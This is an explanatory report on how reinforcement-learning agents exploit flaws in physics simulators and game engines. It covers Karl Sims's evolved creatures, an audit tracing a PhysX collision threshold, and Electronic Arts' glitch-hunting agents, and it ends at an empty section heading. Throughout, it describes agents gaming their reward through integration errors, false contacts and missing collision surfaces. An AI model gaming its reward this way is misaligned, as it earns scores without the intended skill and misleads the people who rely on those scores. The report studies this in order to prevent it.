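# Exploitable physics in simulators: repairing the engine or scheduling the training around its flaws

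## How learning agents come to exploit simulated physics

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how simulated objects move and collide. Engineers use simulators to train robots and game characters, because a simulated robot can fall ten thousand times without breaking and a thousand copies of it can practise at once. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. No simulator reproduces physics exactly, and the learning program often increases its score by exploiting the simulator's errors. For example, a simulated animal may travel by jittering against the floor, or a game character may leave a room through the wall.

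This kind of behaviour is called a simulator exploit because it earns reward only where the simulated world departs from what its designers intended. It is useless on a real robot and usually unwelcome in a game. Designers can repair the simulator or arrange the training so that the flaw does less harm. Comparing those options requires knowing where the flaws come from and how a learner finds them.

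### What a physics engine computes in one time step

A simulator is built around a physics engine, the program that computes how simulated bodies move and collide. The engine advances the world in small time steps, often a few thousandths of a second long, and repeats the same calculation at each step. MuJoCo, an engine widely used by robotics researchers, is a good example because the *Computation* chapter of its manual lists the operations in order.

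The engine starts from the position and velocity of every joint and works out where each body is. It then looks for pairs of shapes that touch or nearly touch. Next it adds up the forces from motors, springs and gravity, and calculates how the bodies would accelerate if nothing were in their way. The contact solver, which computes the forces between touching bodies and separates bodies that overlap, corrects that acceleration. Finally the integrator uses the corrected acceleration to move everything forward by one step. The equation behind all this is Newton's second law for a jointed body:

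M·a + c = τ + Jᵀ·f

Here M is the inertia of the body, a its acceleration, c the combined effect of gravity and rotation, and τ the force from motors and springs. The contact forces are f, and Jᵀ converts them into forces at the joints. Most of this is routine, but MuJoCo's developers single out f as the hard part. *Rigid collision*, from the newer engine Genesis World, divides the work in much the same way. Each step first finds the touching bodies and then computes the forces that keep them apart.

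### Where the errors enter

Integration is the easiest place to see an error grow. The simplest rule, Euler's method, takes the velocity at the start of a step and assumes that it holds until the end. For a weight on a spring, with position x, velocity v and angular frequency ω, a step of length h gives

x′ = x + h·v and v′ = v − h·ω²·x

The weight's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². When the new values are substituted into that expression, the cross terms cancel, leaving the old energy times (1 + h²ω²). A real frictionless spring keeps its energy constant, but the simulated one gains energy at every step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that swings three times a second multiplies its energy by about 33 every second. A weight that swings once in three seconds gains only about 4% a second, which a little friction would hide, so someone who tests the engine with slow, ordinary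 motion may never notice the error.

MuJoCo's developers leave this rule out in favor of a variant that updates the velocity first and then uses the new value to move the body. Better rules still produce errors, sometimes in opposite directions. The manual includes a complicated pendulum that quickly diverges under two of the engine's integrators, loses energy under another, and conserves it well only under the most elaborate one. A shorter time step reduces these errors but slows the simulation, so every designer accepts some error in exchange for speed.

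Finite time steps cause a different problem in collisions. An engine that checks for overlap only at the end of each step can miss a collision. A ball travelling at 50 metres per second covers half a metre in a hundredth of a second, enough to pass through a thin wall between two checks. A slower body may end the step partly inside the wall. The engine then pushes it out, and if the push is stronger than a real contact would supply, the body leaves with more energy than it had before the collision. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, describes soft robots that used this push to move. The simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, the long steps let their undersides sink into the ground before the engine detected the overlap,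 and the corrective force made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

Rounding errors occur because a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. These errors are mostly tiny, but a number too large for its storage can overflow and register as a very different value. In another case from the same collection, an evolved program for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier applied a force so large that it overflowed and registered as zero, so the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

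Other gaps come from the way engines simplify collisions rather than from arithmetic. A world of 1,000 shapes contains 499,500 pairs that might collide, and no engine examines them all in detail. MuJoCo ignores collisions between shapes on the same body and, by default, between a moving body and the one it is attached to. It also replaces every mesh with its convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that encloses it. A bowl imported as a single mesh therefore collides as if it were full to the brim, unless the designer rebuilds it from several convex pieces.

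*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that a world reconstructed from camera scans can look complete but have no surfaces to bump into until somebody adds them. AI agents now build scenes of this kind too. In one evaluation it cites, on indoor scans, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra left 24 pairs of furniture overlapping, while a specialised pipeline left none. A designer can also give the agent a force that it should not have. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, discussed further in a later section, could propel themselves while standing on a box.

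### Why a learner has no reason to tell a skill from a fault

In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy, a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses each action from what the agent senses. The agent practises in episodes, each running from a starting state to an end, and collects a numerical reward along the way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. At first the agent acts more or less at random. The policy keeps some randomness later for exploration, which means trying actions the agent does not yet favour. After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

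For one common family of algorithms, the policy-gradient methods, the adjustment in its simplest form is

Δθ ∝ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, R for the total reward of the episode, and π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability that the policy gave to the action it took in situation sₜ. It is worth looking at what is missing. The formula has no term for the engine's equations and none for the designer's intention. One episode in which a robot walks across a room and another in which the contact solver flings it across enter the sum in the same form. If the flung robot arrives sooner and so earns more, its actions get the larger push.

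Nathan Lambert, a reinforcement-learning researcher, also argues in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* that the optimizer can work only with the world it is in and the tools it has for changing that world. An odd feature of the simulator is one of those tools. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, explaining that such a system keeps trying new strategies and adopts whatever works. This process produced AlphaGo's most admired move, which broke the conventions of human play, and it also produces exploits, so a designer cannot switch off cheating separately.

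The algorithm can only reinforce what the agent has sampled, so a fault the agent never triggers has no effect on its policy, however much reward it would bring. If exploration triggers a certain fault once in a million episodes, a run of 10,000 episodes will almost certainly miss it, while a run of ten million will meet it about ten times. The chance of an exploit therefore depends on optimization pressure, or how hard the training searches for reward. This pressure increases with the number of attempts, the amount of exploration and the capability of the learner, and it has risen steeply. Isaac Gym, which runs the physics and the training on the same graphics processor, brought reported speedups of two to three orders of magnitude over pipelines that simulate on ordinary processors, according to *Physical AI*. At that speed, training can run enough episodes to trigger faults that were once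 too rare to matter.

### Karl Sims's creatures

The classic case predates modern reinforcement learning. In 1994 Karl Sims, then at the computer maker Thinking Machines, bred virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. Each had a small neural network that drove its joints, and both the body and the network could mutate. A typical population held 300 creatures. The program simulated each one for about ten seconds, scored it on swimming, walking or jumping, kept the best fifth, and replaced the rest with the survivors' mutated and recombined offspring. This method selects among whole creatures instead of adjusting a single policy, but like reinforcement learning it optimizes only the score.

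The swimmers were simulated without gravity, and a simple drag force resisted every moving surface. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, recount that the first version of the simulator used Euler's method, which coped with typical motion. But some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the integration errors accumulated, adding surplus energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The weakness is related to the one seen with a weight on a spring, since fast motion makes the error large in both cases. Among the jumpers, a creature that knocked two of its own corners together in a certain way triggered an error in the collision code that threw it into the air.

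Sims repaired the simulator. The version he published used a more accurate integrator that estimated its own error and shortened the time step when the error grew, usually taking one to five steps for every thirtieth of a second. This was probably his fix for the twitching swimmers. When two bodies overlapped by more than a set tolerance, the program went back and took a smaller step. It also discarded creatures whose parts stayed stuck inside one another at birth. After these repairs, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that broke no physical law.

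Sims expected at the time that evolving creatures would sooner or later find any energy leak, even one caused by rounding errors. He thought letting them find bugs was an amusing, somewhat lazy way to debug a simulator, and probably not the most practical one. Tom Ray, who later bred virtual pets in a similar way, reports in *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* that the physics was the hardest part of Sims's program to write and took more than 95% of the computing time.

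These stories are good evidence that exploits happen, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often. Lehman and colleagues picked the most striking cases from 90 submissions, more than twenty years after Sims's experiments. Dharna and colleagues, in a newer collection of 26 cases from across machine learning, judge that models trained by reinforcement learning are exceptionally prone to exploits. They also chose anecdotes and did not count failures in a representative sample.

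### Three kinds of flaw

Sims's walkers also exploited their simulation, but not through a flaw in the engine. He scored them on average speed over the ground, hoping for legs or snake-like crawling, but got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some with a somersault at the end to carry them further. A real tower falls too, so a better integrator would not have helped. Sims instead let each body collapse and settle before scoring began, so that height no longer raised the score.

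That is a badly chosen reward. The physics is sound but the score favours the wrong behaviour, so the remedy is to change the score or the conditions under which it counts. The twitching swimmers exploited an error in how the engine computed motion, which has to be fixed in the engine's code or numerical settings. The filled-in bowl is an omission in the world built on the engine. The engine works as its manual describes, and the designer has to supply the missing shape, surface or limit. One can usually tell the cases apart by asking whether the behaviour would also work in reality and, if not, whether the engine broke its own rules or followed them in an incomplete world. The categories can overlap, since a time step that is too long for one particular body could count as an engine error or as a careless choice by the person who set it.

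This report covers errors in the physics engine and omissions from the simulated world. It discusses rewards only where designers use them to steer an agent away from such a flaw.

Repair, or hardening, changes the engine or the simulated world so that an exploit no longer works. The alternative is a training schedule, or curriculum, which leaves the flaw in place. It presents tasks, rewards, starting states or physics settings in a planned order that is meant to teach the agent the intended behaviour first.

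The choice between repairing the engine and scheduling training around its flaws depends on three questions. The first is whether repair can ever be complete, since a stronger learner may find flaws that a weaker one missed. The second is whether staged training prevents exploitation or only delays it until the agent samples a flaw and finds that it increases reward. The third is which approach still works when the agent, task or engine changes, or when the policy has to run on a real robot.

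## The case for repairing the engine

Every agent that trains in a simulator uses the same physics engine, so fixing a fault removes it for all of them. Later agents can't exploit that fault, even if they have a different body, a different reward and a more powerful learning algorithm. A training schedule, by contrast, shapes only one policy, so a team that trains another policy in the same simulator has to build its own schedule.

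Repairing the engine also makes scores meaningful again. Engineers treat success in a simulator as evidence that a policy can do the task, which is justified only if the policy can't succeed any other way. An exploit lets a policy succeed without the required skill. A fault can also make a policy fail when it did everything right.

Repair is worthwhile even if the engine never becomes perfect. Dharna and colleagues recount that OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents kept finding physics bugs after the researchers had fixed an early one, but each fix still permanently removes a fault that every later learner could exploit. The argument does require that someone can trace the fault. According to *Physical AI*, an engineer can usually trace an error in a hand-written engine to a parameter, a missing mechanism or a solver setting. That is much harder when the simulator is a neural network, because no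 single weight holds the error.

### How engines treat overlapping bodies

Engines differ in how they undo the overlaps that finite time steps produce, and the choice affects both speed and realism.

NVIDIA's PhysX engine treats contact as a hard constraint. It pushes overlapping bodies apart within one time step, at any speed up to a limit the user can set. Clearing a 20-millimetre overlap in a 4-millisecond step takes a speed of 5 metres per second, however gently the bodies met. This does little harm while overlaps stay tiny, and stiff objects behave stiffly.

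MuJoCo uses soft constraints, which let bodies sink into each other slightly and then ease them apart over several steps. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, a manual chapter for an engine that follows MuJoCo's convention, gives the rule. If φ is the violation of the constraint (here, the depth of the overlap) and φ̇ is the rate at which it changes, the solver aims for the acceleration

a = −b·φ̇ − k·φ

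The term with k drives the overlap towards zero, and the term with b slows the motion so that the bodies do not bounce. The engine derives k and b from a damping ratio and a time constant, which is roughly how long the overlap takes to decay. MuJoCo's default time constant is 20 milliseconds, or five steps of 4 milliseconds.

MuJoCo's developers defend soft contact partly because it is easier to compute. Hard contact with friction leads to NP-hard optimization problems, meaning that no known method solves the worst cases quickly, so many engines take poorly documented shortcuts. The soft version is a convex problem, which has no false optima to get stuck in, and for typical robots ten passes of a simple solver come close enough to the exact answer. The developers also argue that softness is realistic, since every material gives a little and engineers usually make the parts of a robot that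 touch things soft on purpose.

They concede some small errors. For example, an object can begin to slip only if it also moves slightly away from the surface. *Physical AI* adds a more worrying case, a tight-fitting assembly task in which a soft contact may let a part slide into place where the real part would jam. A policy could learn to rely on that. Shortening the time constant makes the contact stiffer but also makes the equations more difficult to solve accurately.

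Ferguson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Intersection-free Rigid Body Dynamics*, took a different route with an engine called Rigid IPC, which guarantees that no step ends in an intersection. It chooses each new set of positions by minimizing a total cost, and part of that cost is a barrier around every surface:

B(d) = −(d − D)² · ln(d/D) when 0 < d < D, and 0 when d ≥ D

Here d is the gap between two surfaces and D is a small distance the user chooses. As d approaches zero, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity and the barrier term rises without limit, so a solution with touching surfaces can never minimize the objective. A large move could still skip past the barrier, as a fast ball passes through a wall in a simpler engine. Rigid IPC therefore checks the whole path of every move before accepting it and shortens the move if surfaces would collide.

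Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less efficient than the alternatives. It also needs a starting scene with no overlap, and many existing scenes would not meet that requirement. A world without intersections can still have the wrong friction or stiffness, because those values have to be measured.

Speed matters when training needs millions of episodes. *ConCent* (2026), which trains robots from a single demonstration, compares full physical contact with a faster scheme that replaces most contacts with a penalty formula. With 256 simulated copies running at once, the penalty scheme was about 1.3 times as fast. With 512 or more, full contact produced more simultaneous contacts than the graphics processor's fixed buffer could hold. The simulator dropped the excess contacts, so the surfaces involved no longer pushed back, and training broke down in all three runs. Careful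 contact modelling may thus introduce a new fault when the hardware cannot support the scale of training.

### Tracing a fault with SimuGuard

In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced one fault from a spoiled episode to a single number in the engine's code. They worked mainly with RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of tasks for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX. In one episode, a policy places a can in a basket and lets go. Within a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out, and the benchmark records a failure. A video shows the can flying out but not the cause, because the jump in speed happens between two camera frames.

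The team's auditing tool, SimuGuard, records every object's position, speed and contacts at every physics step. An object becomes a candidate if it has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step. It must then travel at least 4 centimetres and either fly free briefly or stay in violent contact with its container.

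Many ordinary events would pass that test, so SimuGuard compares the object's speed with the speed gravity could have given it. A fall through a height Δz produces a speed of √(2g·Δz), and the tool keeps an event only if the object moved more than 1.5 times as fast. After a drop of 20 centimetres, for example, free fall gives about 2 metres per second, so the tool keeps the event only if the object moved faster than about 3. A similar comparison removes events in which the object was riding in something the robot pushed.

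Five robotics engineers, who did not know where the clips came from, judged 37 of 40 flagged events in the can task physically implausible, and none of 20 deliberately difficult comparison clips. The detector did worse on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, where fewer than a third of the flagged episodes contained a real fault, so a person still has to check the episodes it flags.

SimuGuard next replays the episode exactly, rebuilding the scene from its random seed and applying the recorded motor commands. It has to start from the beginning, rather than just before the moment of interest, because PhysX carries internal contact data from step to step that the user cannot save and restore. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* also lists this restriction. Zhou and colleagues replayed 96 failed episodes, 2.42 million steps in all, and every recorded number matched. The match must be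 exact because tiny differences grow quickly once objects touch. If the replay drifted by itself, nobody could tell whether a changed setting had made the difference.

The team replayed each failure exactly until 0.1 seconds before the can's first ejection, then changed one parameter. Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies to 1 metre per second turned 18 of 21 failures into successes. Making the can ten times as heavy fixed 14, and adding solver iterations fixed 12. Of the three changes, only the speed limit kept the can slow. When the team applied the changes from the first step instead, all three also fixed failures that contained no ejection, so that comparison was useless for finding a cause.

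### A threshold of the wrong size

The separation speed explained why the ejection was so violent, but not why PhysX found an overlap. In the recordings, the can and the basket wall were clearly apart one step before the ejection. One step later, PhysX registered a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres, although the can had moved less than a millimetre. In the 35 episodes the team traced, the two pieces of geometry involved were typically 15 millimetres apart.

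PhysX measures the gap between two convex shapes with an algorithm known as GJK. The algorithm works with a small auxiliary figure, such as a triangle, and refines it until it finds the closest points of the two shapes. A triangle so thin that it is practically a line would cause trouble, so the engine discards it. PhysX 5.3.1 discards a triangle with corners a, b and c if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with all lengths in metres. The number on the right is the rounding precision of ordinary single-precision arithmetic, and it looks negligible. But for a right triangle with two equal sides of length L, the left-hand side is L⁴. The engine therefore throws away every such triangle whose equal sides are shorter than about 1.9 centimetres, including perfectly well-shaped ones. Simulated baskets have thin walls made of small pieces, and the piece involved in the 22-metre-per-second ejection measured 12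 by 20 by 15 millimetres.

Once GJK has discarded a good triangle, it stops early and returns points that are not the closest ones. The engine then picks a face on the wrong side of the wall. Measured from that face, the gap plus the thickness of the wall looks like a deep overlap, which the solver removes within one step, as it does any overlap. Removing 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of about 5.4 metres per second, close to the typical change in the can's velocity, which the team measured as 4.36 metres per second.

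PhysX 5.4.0 uses 2⁻⁴⁶ instead, which lowers the critical side length to about a third of a millimetre. Zhou and colleagues ran the contact code outside the simulator on the recorded positions. The old threshold reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced, while the new one produced none and left four genuine overlaps unchanged.

NVIDIA had already changed the number, but RoboTwin's simulator, SAPIEN, came with its own copy of the older PhysX, which still had the fault. A repair therefore does not protect every later agent, only those that train on the repaired copy.

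The team also ran a stress test of how different engines handle real overlaps. They placed the can at rest in 300 positions in its basket, and in nearly all of them the can overlapped the basket. They then ran the simulation for half a second with no robot. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and travelled 4 centimetres.

| Engine and setting | Positions from which the can was thrown | Exit speed (m/s) | Time to remove the overlap (ms) |
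|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 | 2.6 |
| PhysX, can ten times as heavy | 90% | 6.86 | 3.3 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 | 1.4 |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 16.5 |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 169 |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 | 38.6 |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 | 10.6 |

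Increasing the number of solver iterations, the usual way to improve accuracy, made the can leave almost twice as fast, presumably because the solver came closer to removing the whole overlap in one step. MuJoCo's low figure depends on its soft contacts, and it rose to 42% when the team shortened the time constant.

MuJoCo can also register false contacts. On LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, the audit found a registered contact 243 millimetres deep between a mug and part of a microwave, while the engine's own distance measurement gave 1.4 millimetres. Soft contact made the consequence milder, and the mug left the gripper at only 1.57 metres per second, but the episode still failed.

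### What the repair changed

Zhou and colleagues changed that one constant in RoboTwin's copy of PhysX and ran new episodes on five tasks involving thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA, a robot model that predicts upcoming video along with its actions, succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the original engine. The number of episodes with an ejection fell from 12 to zero. On 39 other tasks, the model's success count changed little, from 721 to 719 out of 780.

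The nine-point gain is uncertain. Of the 83 starting scenes that both runs shared, eight succeeded only in the repaired engine and two only in the original, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. A second policy, HyVLA, provides firmer evidence. In a follow-up run of 200 episodes per engine, it succeeded 179 times in the original engine and 196 times in the repaired one, and the number of episodes with an ejection fell from 30 to none.

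In this case the fault mostly hurt the policies, which had not learned to exploit it. Of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on the five tasks in the main audit, 40 contained an ejection. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations, which use every object's exact position and involve no learning, failed in the same way. Ejections also occurred in 19 successful episodes, mostly in the can task, where a thrown can may land back in the basket by luck.

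The audit is therefore a good example of how to repair an engine, but only indirect evidence about exploits. A learner could still easily exploit the same error. The can gained 2.4 joules from nothing, and if a task rewarded throwing it far, reinforcement learning would favor actions that produced more of this spurious energy.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a simulator flaw that favoured the policy. Neural networks were trained to imitate the physics of a four-legged robot from 10,000 recorded moments, none of which included a fall. Policies trained inside single-network versions of these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a physics engine. A repair would have to start with recordings of falls, because there was no constant to correct.

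Repair also brought RoboTwin's model rankings closer to those on a real robot, at least in a small comparison. HyVLA ranked first among five models in the original engine but fourth on the real robot. After the repair, the rank correlation between simulated and real results rose from 0.40 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. But each model had only 30 real trials, and a single success separated third place from fourth. On RoboDojo, where the team removed faulty episodes from the scores instead of repairing the engine, the correlation with real results stayed at 0.81.

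The new threshold did not fix every fault. RoboDojo's false contacts come from the PhysX code that runs on graphics processors, where the threshold has no effect. On RoboLab, objects sometimes stick to an open gripper, and the team has not fixed the cause. In a standard test scene where a heavy cube lands on a light one, PhysX threw the light cube out at 63 metres per second with both the old and new thresholds, because the cubes really do overlap. Neither MuJoCo nor Rigid IPC threw it.

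### Limiting the symptom

PhysX's documentation recommends a lower separation speed for bodies that start out overlapping. Limiting it to 1 metre per second improved results on one task but worsened them on another, so an engineer who checked only the first could have mistaken the limit for a fix. LingBot-VA completed 81 of 90 episodes of the can task, up from 67. But when it had to place various objects in a basket, its success rate fell from 87.5% in the original evaluation to 50%, or from 90% to 50% on the same 20 starting scenes. HyVLA's fell from 95% to 45.5%. With the threshold corrected and no speed limit, LingBot-VA completed the basket task in all 20 episodes.

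Zhou and colleagues explain the drop only by saying that a limit that stays on for a whole episode "changes the task", and they do not identify the mechanism. In another experiment, they applied the limit to a single object for a fraction of a second in 133 episodes without an ejection, and no outcome changed. The damage therefore seems to come from limiting every body, including the robot's own fingers, all the time. Unity, a game engine with the same setting, warns in its manual that too low a value may leave bodies stuck inside each other. Something similar may have happened between the gripper, object and basket, but nobody has shown it.

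Other adjustments can mislead by raising task success without fixing the collision flaw. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision* guide suggests making very light objects heavier when collisions go wrong. Increasing the can's mass from 10 to 100 grams raised LingBot-VA's success on the can task from 74.4% to 95.6%, a larger gain than the separation limit achieved. Yet in the stress test, PhysX still threw the heavier can from 90% of positions.

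The guide also suggests a larger contact offset, the distance at which the engine begins to consider two shapes a possible contact. In the can task, however, cutting the offset from 10 millimetres to 1 reduced the number of episodes with an ejection from 37 to 4. The guide's advice is sensible in general, but an engineer can't tell which part of it applies without knowing the cause of the fault, and a better score is poor evidence that the fault has gone.

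### Replaying a success under different settings

Few teams have the resources to audit every behaviour like this. For behaviour that has already succeeded, *Physical AI* recommends a less demanding check, replaying a sample with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or slightly different contact settings and discarding whatever no longer works. The best time to do this is before the behaviour becomes training data, since one unnoticed artifact may end up in thousands of examples.

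A real skill should not depend on the size of the simulator's time step, but an artifact can depend on it heavily. Under Euler's method, the energy of the fast-swinging weight grew by a factor of 33 per second. Halving the time step cuts that factor to about 6, and steps of a thousandth of a second cut it to 1.4. A creature that used this extra energy to swim would slow down sharply when replayed with a smaller time step, while one that pushed against the water would swim at nearly the same speed.

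The SimuGuard results suggest that the check can miss an exploit if it changes only one setting. Someone could tighten the solver in RoboTwin and still see the can fly, so a behaviour that relied on the ejection might well pass. Varying several settings, especially those that govern contact, is safer. Switching to a different engine is a stricter version of the same test.

Sound behaviour can also fail when replayed in a repaired engine. Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded actions from 197 successful LingBot-VA episodes, none of them flagged, and 27 failed. The new threshold slightly altered ordinary contacts during the grasp, and the recorded actions stay the same even when the can sits a few millimetres off. Letting the policy choose its actions again avoids this problem, but it then takes many episodes to distinguish a real difference from chance. A failed replay is therefore a reason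 to inspect the episode, and a team that automatically discards every episode that fails will lose some good data.

The check also covers only behaviour that some agent has already produced. Game studios go further and train agents to hunt for glitches.

### What agents learn when the geometry is right

Repairing the engine can take exploits away from the agent, but it can also give the agent strategies that the flawed engine ruled out. For example, an engine that replaces a drawer handle with its convex hull fills in the loop, so a simulated gripper can only pinch the handle from outside. Changing the order of tasks or rewards can't teach the robot to put a finger through the loop, because the simulated handle has no opening.

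Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-IKEA*, rebuilt this part of the world with care. They combined 83 real IKEA handles and knobs with cabinets to make 1,079 simulated pieces of furniture. An automatic method divided each object's shape into hundreds of small convex pieces, so that loops and grooves stayed open. To measure how well the collision surface Q matched the visible surface P, the team took many points on Q and averaged their distances to P:

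E = (1/|Q|) · Σ (distance from q to the nearest point of P), summed over all q in Q

A large value means that the collision shape extends beyond the visible object. The team also measured in the other direction, from P to Q. They gave the drawers three levels of resistance, with friction and damping roughly doubling from one level to the next.

A comparison made before any training covered three ways of opening a drawer: a scripted pinch and pull, GraspGen (a model that predicts where to grip), and a person controlling the robot remotely. On handles with a loop, all three did well at low resistance. At high resistance, the scripted pull never succeeded and GraspGen succeeded 11% of the time, while people opened every drawer because they hooked a finger through the loop and no longer depended on friction. On knobs, which have no loop, people succeeded only 38% of the time at high resistance,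 and on narrow finger-pulls 35%.

The team then trained an agent by reinforcement learning in the accurate world, and it learned to thread a finger through the loop before pulling. The best saved version of the policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time at all three levels of resistance, but the success rates of many other versions from the same run collapsed at high resistance. The team picked the best version using those same three tests, so its success rate might well be lower on a new test.

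Xu and colleagues conclude that physical accuracy is a prerequisite for robust manipulation, but their comparison supports a weaker claim. They state that agents trained with coarse collision shapes settled for pinching and pulling, but they give no success rates for those agents. The human results partly make up for this by showing that hooking works in the accurate world and that friction alone does not.

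This work combined the repair with a training schedule. The agent earned reward in four stages, from approaching the handle to opening the drawer, and for the first 900 training iterations the handle and the robot's base started in fixed positions. The accurate handle made hooking possible, and the staged training may have helped the agent discover that technique.

Most of the work was done by hand. People had to separate each model into parts, remove internal details that would collide with one another, and trim pieces that the automatic division had enlarged, since these could jam a drawer in its frame. Finer geometry also places new demands on the engine. Real-IKEA runs on MuJoCo, but the old PhysX threshold mishandled small convex pieces. If these cabinets were moved to a simulator that still uses PhysX 5.3.1, the small pieces that leave the handles open might cause the engine to throw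 objects off them.

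## How game studios use learning agents to find glitches

Game studios train agents to find glitches before players do. Studios want a record of where each agent went and what happened there. They can discard the policy afterwards, since the agent never appears in the finished game.

### Why studios automate testing

Large games contain far more than people can test by hand. Jonas Gillberg of DICE, the Electronic Arts studio behind the Battlefield series, put the time needed to test every map and mode of Battlefield V for one hour at 2,304 hours of play. In their 2021 talk *Towards Advanced Automated Game Testing with AI*, Gisslén and Tollmar of SEED, Electronic Arts' research group, equated that to a full working day for 288 people. Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing in AAA Games*, estimated that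 testing all 601 features of the same game by hand would take about half a million hours, or 300 work-years. (AAA is the industry's term for its biggest productions.) Testers also have to repeat much of this work whenever the game changes.

Electronic Arts already has scripted bots that play its games. In its AutoPlayers system, a tester scripts an objective, such as defending a point on the map, and the navigation system works out a route. Such bots usually follow a navigation mesh, which marks the surfaces where the designers expect characters to walk.

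The bots' main weakness as testers is that they rely on the mesh. A bot that follows the mesh walks round walls, so it never tests whether they are solid. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that players often get stuck in places where nobody expected them to go, which the mesh rarely covers. Scripts also take a lot of work to maintain, since a change to the game often means rewriting them.

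### An agent with a controller and no map

Bergdahl and colleagues at SEED gave their agent a player's controls and no navigation mesh. At each step the agent receives numbers describing its position relative to a goal, its speed and orientation, whether it is climbing or touching the ground, and how soon it can jump again. Twelve rays cast in different directions detect what is nearby. The agent can move forwards or backwards, turn, sidestep and jump. It receives a small reward for moving closer to the goal and an equal penalty for moving away.

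The team trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how much a single update can change the policy. PPO compares the probability of each action under the new policy with its probability under the old one:

ratio = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

SEED used a limit of 0.2 in its next study, so raising a good action's ratio above 1.2 or lowering a bad action's ratio below 0.8 does not further improve the training objective. This limits how much one lucky episode can change the policy at once.

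One test map had a wall with no collision surface, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. The wall looked normal, but a character could walk through it and reach the goals sooner. Heat maps showed that the agents' visits were spread evenly over the map after 5 million steps. By the end of training, the visits were concentrated on a nearly optimal path through the wall. A scripted bot on the same map kept to its navigation mesh and never used the shortcut.

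A second map contained five areas that trapped any character that entered. The researchers plotted each agent's position when its episode timed out, and the points clustered in all five areas.

The agents needed 88.2 million frames to learn to use the shortcut and reach 80% of the maximum reward on the map with the faulty wall. The number ranged from 50 million to a billion across all the maps. SEED's five machines processed about 10,000 interactions a second, which the team estimated matched the output of 3,000 human players. At that rate, 88.2 million frames would take two and a half hours at most.

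The researchers had planted all of these faults themselves and placed the goals so that the agent would benefit from walking through the wall. The experiment therefore shows that a reward-seeking agent will find and use a fault that helps it, but not how many unknown faults it would find in a real game. Finding this particular fault may not require a learning agent, since a short program could list every visible object that has no collision surface. In a real game, though, the list would include grass, smoke and curtains, and somebody would have to check it.

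### Rewarding agents for going somewhere new

A goal-seeking agent that has found a shortcut keeps using it, so it visits the rest of the map less and less. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues removed the goal and rewarded the agent only for novelty, an approach known as curiosity.

Their program keeps a list of visited points. If the agent is more than 5 metres from every point on the list, its position becomes a new point with a count of 1. Otherwise the count of the nearest point goes up by one. The reward is

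R = 0.5 · (1 − N/500)

where N is the count for that point. The first visit earns almost 0.5, the hundredth earns 0.4, and the five-hundredth earns nothing, so the agents gradually lose any reason to stay in familiar places. The 5-metre spacing was a compromise found by trial and error. A shorter distance gives the program too many points to track, while a longer one makes rewards so rare that the agents struggle to learn.

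Episodes last one minute of game time. Each new one starts at a point that some agent has already reached, and rarely visited points are more likely to be chosen. If an agent climbs halfway up a tower, later agents may start from there.

The test map was 500 metres long, 500 metres wide and 50 metres high, with climbable walls, lifts and long sequences of jumps. In roughly 24 hours, 320 agents sharing one policy covered about 90% of it. Agents that acted at random, with starting points chosen by the same rule, reached only the easily accessible areas.

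The agents found the planted faults, including a missing collision box in the outer wall, and several that nobody had planted. They climbed a badly sloped corner that let them skip a lift, and got stuck in a gap between two platforms. In one early version of the map, an agent wedged itself between two objects and the physics engine threw it into the sky. This resembles how the can flew out of RoboTwin's basket, although Gordillo and colleagues did not trace the cause inside the engine.

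The novelty reward here depends only on an agent's position. An agent earns nothing extra for reaching a familiar spot at an unusual speed or for pressing against a wall at an odd angle, so the agents will find a fault that depends on speed or precise contact only if they happen to trigger it on their way somewhere new.

### Wuji and the faults it missed

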